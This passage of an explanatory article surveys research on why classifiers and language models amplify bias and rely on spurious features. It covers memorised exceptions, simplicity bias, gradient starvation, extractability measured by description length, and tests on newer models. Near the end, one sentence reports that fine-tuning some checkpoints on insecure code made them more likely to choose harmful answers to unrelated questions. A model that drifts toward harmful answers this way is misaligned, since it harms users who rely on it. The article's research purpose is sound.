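The formula concerns classes and does not mention groups. If two groups have the same share of positives and equally informative features, the model over-predicts equally for both and no gap appears. A disparity requires the groups to differ in one of these respects, as the formula shows when applied to each group separately:

| Groups 1 and 2 | Truly positive | Predicted positive | Gap in data | Gap in predictions |
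|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alike (distance 0.5) | 75% and 75% | 98.8% and 98.8% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Different shares of positives (distance 0.5) | 25% and 75% | 1.2% and 98.8% | 50 points | 98 points |
| Features more informative for group 1 (distances 3 and 0.5) | 75% and 75% | 75.9% and 98.8% | 0 points | 23 points |

When the groups have different shares of positives, a model can exaggerate the difference only if it can tell the groups apart, but group membership need not be one of its inputs. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* describes how a model that predicts rearrest treats traits that correlate with being Black as signs of high risk. It concludes that any model trained for maximum accuracy on a biased outcome will be more biased than its data. The formula supports a narrower claim, because informative features almost eliminate this kind of amplification.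 With a distance of 3 instead of 0.5, shares of 25% and 75% become 24% and 76%.

Features can be less informative for a group because the model has seen few examples of it. In the automated scoring of students' answers, Wang and colleagues trace amplification to too many falsely high scores for fluent speakers and too many falsely low scores for English learners. They expect this pattern when the data include few English learners, because ordinary training minimises the average error and a small group contributes little to it.

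### Too much weight on weak features

Leino and colleagues also found over-prediction in a case where the formula gives none. They created data with two equally common classes. Each class had one strong feature pointing to it. There were also many weak features, whose averages differed little between the classes relative to their spread, and these all pointed to class 1. They then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. They used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps.

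With few training examples, the model gave the weak features more weight than the best classifier would. Overweighting one feature hardly matters, but hundreds of errors in the same direction add up, and chance variation in the weak features then leads the model to misclassify members of class 0 as class 1. With 1,000 weak features, the model predicted class 1 about 74% of the time instead of 50%. The excess grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples.

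The training method matters as well as the data. Gradient descent exaggerated the bias by about the same amount with every loss function Leino and colleagues tried, while other ways of fitting a linear classifier exaggerated it less, and less consistently.

The best evidence that a model can avoid this over-prediction comes from a prostate dataset with nearly equal classes. The original model over-predicted one class by 47.3 percentage points. Removing its weak features reduced that to 10.0 points and raised accuracy from 52.7% to 90.2%. Only 44.4% of the features pointed to the more common class, so the number of features pointing each way does not explain this case, and their weights must matter more.

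Fine-tuning on a small dataset probably creates similar conditions, because a pre-trained network supplies many features and a new last layer has to set their weights from a few examples. Leino and colleagues treat a deep network this way, as a feature extractor followed by a linear classifier. They measured an excess of 7.7 points in a network that labelled celebrity photographs as attractive or not, even though the two classes were almost equal in size.

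### Memorising the exceptions

A model with enough parameters to fit every training example can memorise the counterexamples to a spurious feature and rely on that feature for everything else. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested this on two image tasks. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label was blond or not and the spurious feature was gender. In Waterbirds, the label was waterbird or landbird and the spurious feature was the background. Ordinary training gave poor results on the worst group at every model size, so Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues weighted the examples to make each group count equally.

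| Data and model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, small model | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the models that did worst on the rare groups. The Waterbirds models had this problem even though they used good general features from a fixed, pre-trained network.

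Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by the number of examples a model has to memorise. Suppose the spurious feature is wrong for 300 of 3,000 training examples. A model that follows it must memorise those 300. If the core feature is noisy and wrong for 20% of all examples, a model that follows it must memorise 600. Training tends to end at the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising more examples requires larger weights, so the model tends to follow the spurious feature. If the core feature were wrong for only 5% of examples, a model that follows it would need to memorise only 150, so training would tend to favour the core feature instead.

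The simulations fit this account. With 3,000 examples, 10% of them counterexamples, and a core feature much noisier than the spurious one, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, or when noise replaced the spurious feature, larger models did better on the worst group. Larger models therefore do worse on that group only if counterexamples are rare and the spurious feature is informative enough compared with the core feature.

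The account also explains why weighting failed. In the linear case, once a model fits every training example, gradient descent approaches the same classifier with or without the weights. Discarding majority examples does change the classifier, because fewer of them remain to memorise. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data, with groups of equal size, had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

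Sagawa and colleagues proved their result only for a linear classifier with added noise features it can use to memorise examples. With enough of these features, the classifier's worst-group error is at least two thirds, while without them it can stay below a quarter. The proof assumes that at most one example in 2,001 contradicts the spurious feature, far fewer than in the simulations. The evidence for less extreme data and for neural networks comes from experiments.

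### How an easy feature slows the learning of others

The memorisation account concerns noise, but a model also needs more complicated rules to use some features than others. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules first. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes.

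In one test, each image was a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph. A zero always came with a car, and a one always came with a truck. Four kinds of image network reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs among the test images didn't affect the networks' scores, but shuffling the digits scrambled them. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so it had ignored a feature it could use well.

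The preference for simple features can persist even when it lowers accuracy. Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which the simple feature predicted the right answer 95% of the time and every complex feature predicted it 100% of the time. The networks still relied on the simple feature and were right about 95% of the time on new data. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100%. As with word overlap, a model that follows such a feature everywhere amplifies the association, here from 95% to 100%. The networks were more than 98% accurate on the training data, so they had presumably also memorised many of the exceptions.

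Both datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because no one had a general definition of a feature. They give a definition and a proof, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues' theorem is also limited to such networks.

Gradient starvation offers a step-by-step explanation of why learning one feature can hold back another. The usual loss function for classifiers, cross-entropy, gives each example an influence on training equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Take 1,000 examples in which an easy feature agrees with the label 950 times and the core feature always does:

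1. At the start, the model gives each label a probability of 0.5. Each example contributes 0.5 to learning the core feature, so the total is 500.
2. Once the model has learned the easy feature and trusts it at 95%, the 950 ordinary examples contribute 0.05 each and the 50 counterexamples 0.95 each. The total is now 95, and half of it comes from the counterexamples.
3. If the model memorises the 50 counterexamples, their half disappears. Nothing then contradicts the easy feature, so the model grows more confident in it and the other half shrinks too.

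Counterexamples to a bias matter far out of proportion to their number, so a few can keep a classifier from exaggerating it if the classifier doesn't simply memorise them.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. It proves that this happens in a simplified setting with two classes, two features and a very wide network that behaves almost like a linear model.

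The paper's experiments go beyond that setting. In one experiment, networks sorted handwritten digits into low and high, and the digits' colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images, against 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. Adding a penalty designed to stop features from interfering with one another raised test accuracy to 68.4%. The network trained with the penalty still learned colour, but also learned the digits' shapes. On CelebA, where blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, ordinary training produced a network with 94.6% average accuracy but only 40.4% on the group it classified least accurately.

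Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature works just as well on new data, ignoring the others keeps the model from fitting noise. *Gradient Starvation* suggests that this partly explains why large networks generalise well when the test data resemble the training data.

An easy spurious feature sometimes only delays learning of the core feature. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on logical functions whose difficulty they could set exactly, with a constant supply of new examples. The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more reliable, and the delay grew sharply once the spurious feature's correlation with the label passed a threshold. But even when the spurious feature matched the label 99% of the time, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly. These results may differ from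 those of Shah and colleagues because a network that never sees the same example twice cannot rely on memorising exceptions.

Qiu and colleagues qualify the idea that networks learn easy features first. Networks sometimes learned spurious and core features at the same time, so a method that relies on a distinct early stage of spurious learning can fail. Networks also kept the spurious feature in their internal representations after learning the core one.

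### Varying the bias, the network and the data

Most of these experiments measure accuracy or reliance on a feature, but Hall and colleagues measured amplification itself, using the A→T measure and changing one condition at a time. Their two groups were inverted and ordinary images. They randomly divided each dataset's categories into a positive and a negative class, then inverted positive images with probability 0.5 − ε and negative images with probability 0.5 + ε. At ε = 0.3, for example, these probabilities are 20% and 80%. They repeated most experiments 20 times with different random divisions.

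On clothing images, the networks amplified the bias at every intermediate strength, and amplification generally increased with the strength of the bias until the bias was nearly complete. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, amplification peaked at a weaker bias. It became negative when group and class matched perfectly, probably because the networks could recognise inversion in only 96% of these photographs, and a model that sometimes mistakes the group cannot reproduce a perfect association.

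Hall and colleagues varied the capacity of the CIFAR-100 networks by changing their depth from 8 to 110 layers, their width from 4 to 64 channels, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.00001 to 0.01. Each time, amplification was lowest at intermediate capacity and rose on either side. They suggest that a small network has to rely on the easiest feature to extract, here inversion, and that a large one can extract both the group and the object, and uses the group to become more confident and reduce its training loss.

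This differs from the result of Sagawa and colleagues, whose smallest network was most accurate on the worst-performing group. They gave errors on rare groups more weight, so a small model that couldn't memorise the exceptions had to use the core feature. Without such weighting, making a model small doesn't keep it from exaggerating the bias.

The weight decay that gave the best accuracy (0.00019) was lower than the one that gave the least bias amplification (0.00052). Accuracy also kept rising with depth and width after amplification had begun to rise. A developer who tunes only for accuracy can therefore choose a model that amplifies bias more than necessary.

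**Amount of data.** Hall and colleagues trained the networks on between 10% and 100% of the images, with the same number of updates each time. Accuracy always improved with more data, but amplification was greatest at intermediate dataset sizes. Beyond that point, more data reduced amplification, as it did in the logistic regressions of Leino and colleagues. Hall and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on very little data learned accidental patterns and missed the real association between inversion and class, so they had little to amplify. Low amplification in a model trained on a tiny dataset therefore doesn't show that the model is good.

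Larger networks were more overconfident and more prone to amplify bias. Small networks also amplified it strongly, though they were not especially overconfident, so correcting overconfidence would not remove every cause of amplification.

Across 50 networks at ε = 0.3, bias amplification was strong early in training and declined as the networks learned to recognise the objects. It rose slightly each time the training schedule reduced the step size, including near the end.

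The relative ease of the two recognition tasks is a common factor in many of these results, and both the role swap and the blended images tested it. After the swap, the networks weakened the bias early in training, but this effect largely disappeared later. In the blended images, they also weakened the bias while the class image was clearly visible. A core feature that is easy to recognize can thus protect a model, just as an easy spurious feature harms it.

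These experiments cover image classification with two classes and two artificial groups. Real groups differ in many ways at once, and a developer often cannot measure how easily a network recognises them without building a classifier for a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity.

### Why balanced groups can still have unequal errors

Even without a spurious feature, training one model on two groups can increase the difference in their errors. Suppose the correct rule is to multiply the feature by 2 in group 1 and by 1 in group 2. The groups are the same size, but the feature's variance is 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. With unlimited data, separate models would make no error. The best joint model multiplies by 5/3, because group 1's higher variance gives it more influence on the fit. Its mean squared error is 0.22 for group 1 and 0.44 for group 2.

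*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* also accounts for limited data and model size. It derives each group's expected error for linear regression with a penalty on large weights, using a random compression of the inputs to represent the number of parameters. In one set of simulations with balanced groups and no spurious feature, the error gap between groups was generally larger for a shared model than for separate models trained on each group when there were more parameters than examples, and smaller when there were fewer. Amplification could be especially large when the number of features was close to the number of examples.

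A strong penalty or very short training kept the error gap close to that of separate models. This is compatible with the strong early amplification that Hall and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. At the start of training, joint and separate regressions have similar error gaps because they have all learned very little, but a classifier's first predictions can still exaggerate an association with an easy feature.

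The formulas assume normally distributed features and a linear network of unlimited size, so the thresholds may not carry over to ordinary networks. The test with red and green digits described earlier confirmed a predicted reduction in the gap, but much of the support for predicted increases comes from synthetic data. The theory does reproduce an earlier finding from *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, which reports larger disparities in balanced data without obvious shortcuts. That paper's explanation is that one group can be more complex for the model than another.

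### How the favoured group can change during training

A network's predictions can be biased in several different ways over the course of training. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) show in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks first learn how common each label is and give nearly the same output for every input. They prove this for linear networks under certain conditions on the data and also observe it in image networks. At that stage, a 50% cut-off assigns every case to the majority class, whatever its group.

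Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, calculated how quickly a linear classifier trained on two groups learns a spurious feature and the correct rule. It learns the spurious feature in a time proportional to 1/(v + Δ) and the correct rule in a time proportional to 1/Δ, where v measures how far apart the groups lie and Δ measures how much examples vary within a group. In one of their examples, v is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so the classifier learns the spurious feature about 160 times faster than the correct rule. That feature alone gives the right answer for 90% of examples. The classifier relies on it for a long time, then switches almost completely to the correct rule.

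When the two groups also have somewhat different rules, the group with the lower error can change twice:

1. At first, the classifier favours the group that is larger, varies less and has mostly one label.
2. It then favours the group whose examples vary more, because they produce larger updates.
3. In the end, if the learning steps are small, it favours the group with the larger product of population share and standard deviation.

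Jain and colleagues tested the last two stages with a small network that had to detect whether a digit was rotated. One group made up 10% of the images and had a standard deviation of 1, while the other made up 90% and had a standard deviation of 0.2. The small group varied more, so the network learned it faster at first. Multiplying each group's proportion by its standard deviation gives 0.10 for the small group and 0.18 for the large one, so the rule predicts that the large group will do better in the end, and it did. When they also gave the groups different proportions of rotated digits, the additional early stage appeared.

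In a similar test on photographs, average brightness took the role of variation, and the groups' relative sizes made almost no difference until late in training. The exact timings hold only for the linear model, but the reversals also occurred in these nonlinear networks. Jain and colleagues define bias as unequal error between groups, so a reversal changes which group has the higher error and is not in itself evidence of bias amplification.

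### Finding the cause in a trained model

These causes leave different traces, so an investigator can test for them before choosing a remedy:

| Test | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each group's average predicted probability with its true rate | The averages match, but the shares of hard predictions don't | Uninformative features and a cut-off |
| Retrain on larger samples from the same source | Over-prediction of a class steadily shrinks, even with equal classes | Too much weight on weak features |
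| Compare errors on counterexamples in training and on new data | Almost none in training, many on new data | Memorised exceptions |
| Shuffle one feature among the test examples | Accuracy collapses for the easy feature and hardly changes for the core feature | Reliance on an easy feature |
| Train a separate model for each group | The error gap is smaller than in the joint model | Groups that need different rules |

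A model can show more than one of these results. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on an easy but imperfect feature would fail both the shuffling test and the comparison of errors on counterexamples. More data from the same source would give such a model more counterexamples, but also many more examples that confirm the easy feature.

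## Predicting which feature a pre-trained model will rely on

Developers can use the tests in the previous section to look for the cause of a bias in a trained model. With a pre-trained model, they can get a warning before fine-tuning, because how easily the model extracts each of two features at that stage is a fair guide to which one it will rely on afterwards. The procedure below combines the experiments of Warstadt and colleagues with those in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* by Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021).

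1. Check that the model can detect each feature. Fine-tune one copy to recognise only the core feature and another to recognise only the spurious one, then test both on new kinds of sentences.
2. Measure how easily the model extracts each feature.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy on data where the two features always coincide, so that either one predicts every label.
4. Test this copy on examples where the features conflict.
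5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with more and more counterexamples in the training data, and note how many it takes to change the result.

A model that fails step 1 for the core feature cannot rely on that feature, so its errors in step 4 are not evidence of which feature it would rely on if it could detect both. Lovering and colleagues therefore dropped every pair of features that a model could not detect with at least 90% accuracy.

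Asking a model whether an input has a feature is a poor substitute for step 1. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) compared models' own answers about features of optimisation problems with the predictions of simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. In some configurations, the classifiers were more accurate, particularly for complex features. But a successful classifier doesn't prove that the model uses the feature, which only the later steps test. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes experiments that erased information such as parts of speech from a model's internal activity. This sometimes had little effect on performance, even when classifiers had been able to read that information accurately.

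### Four kinds of example

Lovering and colleagues sort examples by which features they have. Suppose the task is to recognise grammatical sentences. The core feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular.

| Kind of example | Sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | The teachers near the lawyer help the cook. | grammatical |
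| Neither feature | The teachers near the lawyers helps the cook. | ungrammatical |
| Spurious feature only | The teachers near the lawyer helps the cook. | ungrammatical |
| Core feature only | The teachers near the lawyers help the cook. | grammatical |

The basic training set has equal numbers of examples with both features and with neither. Lovering and colleagues replaced between 0.1% and 50% of it with counterexamples that have only the spurious feature. A high error rate on new examples of this kind means the model's predictions follow the spurious feature.

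The training data never included core-only examples, so the rule "a sentence is grammatical only if it has both features" fits all of it, including the spurious-only examples. A model that learns this rule will pass the spurious-only test but reject correct sentences that lack the spurious feature. Tests should therefore also include core-only examples when it is possible to write them.

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, explain how one-sided evidence can leave a learner undecided. Suppose colour determines an object's name, and a learner that has seen a green diamond called "dax" and a purple circle called "fep" must name a green circle. A third example, a purple diamond called "fep", shows that not all diamonds are daxes. A learner that looks for the shortest rule will conclude that colour matters and answer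 "dax". A learner that compares the green circle with remembered examples gets no help from the purple diamond, which has neither its colour nor its shape.

In a simple test with two equally easy features, neural networks fell between these two types of learner, and larger networks relied more on comparison with examples. Errors that persist in step 5 therefore don't always mean that the spurious feature is easier, because the model may be using both features at once.

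### Measuring extractability

A classifier's final accuracy is a weak measure of extractability, since a model may detect two features equally well in the end but need far more examples for one of them. Lovering and colleagues use description length, which also counts the effort of getting there. It is the number of bits it takes to send someone the labels for a feature when that person already has the inputs. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes the calculation, known as prequential coding. In the version that works in blocks, it goes as follows:

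1. Send the first block of labels at a cost of 1 bit each, as for coin flips.
2. Train a classifier on the labels sent so far and let it predict the next block. If it gives the correct label a probability of p, that label costs −log₂ p bits.
3. Repeat until there are no labels left, and add up the costs.

Here is an invented example with 800 labels for each of two features:

| Labels | Easy feature: probability of correct label | Cost in bits | Hard feature: probability of correct label | Cost in bits |
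|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.95 | 7 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.6 | 147 |
| 401–800 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.9 | 61 |
| Total | | 111 | | 408 |

After all 800 labels, both classifiers might be 99% accurate, yet the hard feature has cost almost four times as much. To compare the features, Lovering and colleagues compute:

relative extractability = description length of the spurious feature ÷ description length of the core feature

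If the easy feature in the table is the spurious one, the ratio is 111/408 = 0.27. A ratio above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract. Description length grows with the number of labels, so the comparison requires the same number of labels for both features.

Lovering and colleagues train the whole model, not just a classifier on top of it, so their measure reflects how quickly fine-tuning picks up a feature. For each feature, spurious or core, the model learns to distinguish examples with only that feature from examples with neither. When core-only examples are hard to write, it can instead learn to distinguish examples with both features from spurious-only ones, which gave similar estimates on artificial data.

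A description length can exceed 1 bit per label when a classifier overfits its first few examples and then makes confident but wrong predictions. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.01, encoding that label takes 6.6 bits.

### How well extractability predicts reliance

Lovering and colleagues first used sequences of ten numbers and a small network without pre-training. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, and they tried four core features:

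| Core feature | Spurious feature, thousands of bits | Core feature, thousands of bits | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| The first two numbers are the same | 0.42 | 176 | 0.002 |
| Any two neighbouring numbers are the same | 0.37 | 242 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 0.37 | 398 | 0.001 |

When the core feature was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once 200 of the 200,000 training examples (0.1%) were counterexamples. When the core feature was instead a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept relying on the spurious feature even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data. However, three of the four core features are about equally hard, so this experiment compares one very easy feature with three very hard ones and provides little evidence about features of intermediate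 difficulty.

The experiments on English fill in some of that range. Lovering and colleagues wrote templates for 20 pairs of features. The core features concerned three points of grammar: agreement between subject and verb, words such as "ever" that normally need a negation, and verbs that can appear without an object only in certain constructions ("I know what you recognized"). The spurious features included sentence length, tense and the presence of particular words. Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, so a rate of 0.1% meant two counterexamples.

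For each model, they ranked the pairs once by relative extractability and once by the model's average test score across all counterexample rates, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical. They also tried each feature's description length alone in place of relative extractability.

| Model | Relative extractability | Core feature alone | Spurious feature alone |
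|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79 | −0.72 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | −0.26 (not significant) | 0.80 |
| T5 | 0.57 | −0.91 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | −0.56 | 0.55 |
| Network with pre-trained word vectors only | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.44 (not significant) |

Relative extractability predicted scores better than the difficulty of the core feature alone for three of the four fully pre-trained models. For T5, the difficulty of the core feature was the better predictor. Lovering and colleagues had replaced T5's pre-trained text output with a new output layer, which may explain why it needed more data than BERT. Reporting both description lengths as well as their ratio is worthwhile.

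The models relied on the core feature without any counterexamples when it was clearly the easier one, but needed many when it was much harder, even though they could learn it by itself. Lovering and colleagues conclude that an easy feature can keep a model from using a hard one, so fine-tuning may fail to make a model use a feature that pre-training has not already made easy to extract. They suggest that pre-training has encoded a feature well enough only when it is as available to the model as the surface features of the text.

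These correlations don't establish that extractability causes reliance, as Lovering and colleagues acknowledge. The same property of the data or the model could produce both. The two measurements are also closely related, since both involve fine-tuning the same model on sentences from the same templates. To test causation, Lovering and colleagues propose changing a feature's extractability, for example by training the model to parse sentences, and then checking whether the model's reliance on it changes. The natural-language tests also lacked core-only sentences, so a model could score well by using the rule that requires both features.

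### Why a model can represent a feature long before it prefers it

Unlike Lovering and colleagues, Warstadt and colleagues varied the amount of pre-training, but they did not measure description length. Their test set, MSGS, pairs four grammatical features with five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. One grammatical feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and one surface feature is whether the sentence is in title case. They tested the public version of RoBERTa and 12 others, three for each of four amounts of pre-training.

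Each model gets a linguistic bias score, which is the correlation between its predictions and the correct labels on sentences where the two features conflict. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical feature, and −1 means it always follows the surface feature. With equal numbers of each label, a model that labels 80% of the sentences in each class correctly scores 0.6, and one that labels 20% correctly scores −0.6.

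The test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences, so a model cannot score well just by recognising a template. For tasks that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs, the test also uses words that did not occur in training.

Even the models with 1 million words of pre-training passed most of the control tests, which correspond to step 1, and only two grammatical features needed about 100 million. As noted earlier, though, only the public RoBERTa showed much preference for grammar. Counterexamples revealed differences among the other models that the fully ambiguous test had hidden:

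| Words of pre-training | Share of counterexamples at which grammatical features began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (public RoBERTa) | already partway there at 0% |

In one pairing, where irregular past-tense verbs competed with title case, the public RoBERTa switched to the grammatical feature with 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences. The models pre-trained on 100 million and 1 billion words did so reliably only with 100 counterexamples. Real datasets are messier than these templated sentences, so the counts do not apply to them directly.

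Lovering and colleagues' results suggest an explanation for the long delay. The control tests measure whether a model can detect a feature accurately, so a model could pass them even if the grammatical feature is still much harder to extract than the surface one. Further pre-training might then narrow this difference in difficulty until the model's preference changes. Nobody has confirmed this for the MSGS models, because that would require measuring description length at each stage of pre-training.

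The preference also depends on which two features are paired. Most models followed grammar over sentence length without any counterexamples, but strongly preferred title case to grammar. The public RoBERTa usually ignored the word "the" even when that word predicted every label. The amount of training text may not fully explain RoBERTa's advantage, because it is a single model and its text came from more varied sources than the other models' text. Since preferences vary between pairs, a test with one convenient spurious feature can make a model look better or worse than it is.

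### When the easy feature is less reliable

In the two language studies, the core feature always gives the right answer, so any reliance on the spurious feature is a mistake. In real data, the core feature is often noisy, and the best possible classifier then makes some use of the spurious one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore measure reliance against that classifier:

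shortcut bias = the model's reliance on the spurious feature − the best classifier's reliance on it

They distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how often it gives the right label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They used artificial data so that they could vary each separately. They made a feature more available by multiplying its signal, which adds no information about the label. This manipulation provides causal evidence, which the correlations of Lovering and colleagues do not, but the networks were trained from scratch rather than pre-trained.

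When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger shortcut bias, while linear models had very little.

Hermann and colleagues also show mathematically that a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common nonlinear unit, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. Here a is the strength of the feature's signal, and μ is the distance from each class's average to the boundary between the classes, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable feature once its signal is more than 1.28/1.04 = 1.24 times as strong. A linear network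 has no such preference. The derivation relies on several approximations and predicts only the direction of the preference, so 1.24 is not a threshold for real networks.

Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. They trained an image network on the Waterbirds photographs and varied how often the background matched the bird. When it matched more often, accuracy on images with the wrong background fell much more than it would have for the best classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on these images. Networks pre-trained on a large photograph collection showed similar effects.

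A developer can also use these manipulations to check the result of step 2. If the model relies on the spurious feature because it is easy to extract, then making the feature less conspicuous in the training data, without changing how often it matches the label, should reduce that reliance.

### Whether the architecture is a good guide

A model's architecture has some influence on which features it prefers. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, most models preferred surface features on MSGS. But ELC-BERT, a modified version of BERT, often had high positive scores, some well above those of Llama 2, a much larger model.

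But earlier training can matter more than architecture. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used meta-learning to find good starting weights for four kinds of network, and trained 430 models in all. In one task, a network had to learn a logical rule, such as "small and striped", from a few labelled objects, given as either pictures or strings of bits. With five examples, average accuracy across network types and input formats ranged from 64% to 73% with random starting weights, and from 82% to 86% with meta-learned ones.

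A harder task was to sort handwritten characters into 20 classes after seeing five examples of each, where guessing would be right 5% of the time:

| Type of network | Random start, 200 training steps | Meta-learned start, one step |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (no built-in assumptions about images) | 29% | 75% |
| Convolutional network (designed for images) | 74% | 95% |
| LSTM (reads a sequence in order) | 8% | 26% |
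| Transformer (the usual design for language models) | 12% | 90% |

Meta-learning reduced the differences between the architectures here but did not remove them. The transformer almost caught up with the convolutional network, while the LSTM remained far behind. The convolutional network was also the least affected when Bencomo and colleagues restricted the earlier training to ancient or Asian alphabets.

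Their third task shows how a learned preference can override the data. The networks were trained to find remainders after division by numbers from 1 to 20, then had to learn remainders for divisors from 21 to 40. All of them did very badly on the new divisors. An LSTM that received the numbers as bits had a mean squared error of 113, even with noisy examples covering the whole range of inputs. The same design starting from random weights had an error of 38 after one training step. In plots of a similar LSTM, the predictions still followed the patterns of the old divisors, although the examples clearly supported a different pattern.

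The task involves no social bias, but it directly shows that earlier training can make a model worse at learning from new evidence. Two models with the same architecture can therefore behave very differently. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the same point about pre-trained networks in general, whose inductive biases can be entirely different from those of networks trained from scratch. The test therefore has to use the exact weights the developer intends to fine-tune.

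### Evidence from newer models

BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 date from 2018 to 2020, so their results are best treated as historical evidence. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, but they also used GPT-2. No one appears to have directly repeated the description-length experiments on models from 2025 or 2026, but newer studies have repeated the conflict test and found that the problem persists.

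*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) examined a cue based on word frequency. Language models made more errors when the cue was weak or pointed to the wrong answer, and fine-tuning on inference data made them more sensitive to it. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared spurious correlations of 10% and 90% in tasks such as mathematical reasoning and answering questions about documents. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and none of the three training methods was best in every case.

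The nearest recent counterpart to Warstadt and colleagues' study is *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), in which Wen, Wu and colleagues tested copies of the open language model OLMo3 saved at different points in pre-training (checkpoints). In one test, the prompt contained simple sums whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer broke the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter version got 81% of these final sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout.

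Warstadt and colleagues could not have seen such swings, because they compared only a few amounts of pre-training. Most of Wen and colleagues' tests used prompts, and *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) reports that prompting and fine-tuning have different inductive biases. But results also varied when Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same insecure code. Some checkpoints became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, while others became slightly less likely. A result from one checkpoint therefore may not hold for the next, and a developer who updates the base model needs to run the test again.

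A model's success on one dataset is also weak evidence that it will succeed on another. Wen and colleagues reversed the labels on two sets of film reviews, so that "negative" meant a good review, and checked whether models followed the new labels. Across checkpoints, the correlation between accuracy on the two sets was only 0.43. Larger models were more consistent across datasets.

Testing spurious features one at a time can underestimate how much they harm a model's performance. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) put several spurious features that favoured the same answer into each example. Language models did much worse on these than on examples with one such feature. A developer who has found several spurious features in a dataset should test them together as well as separately.

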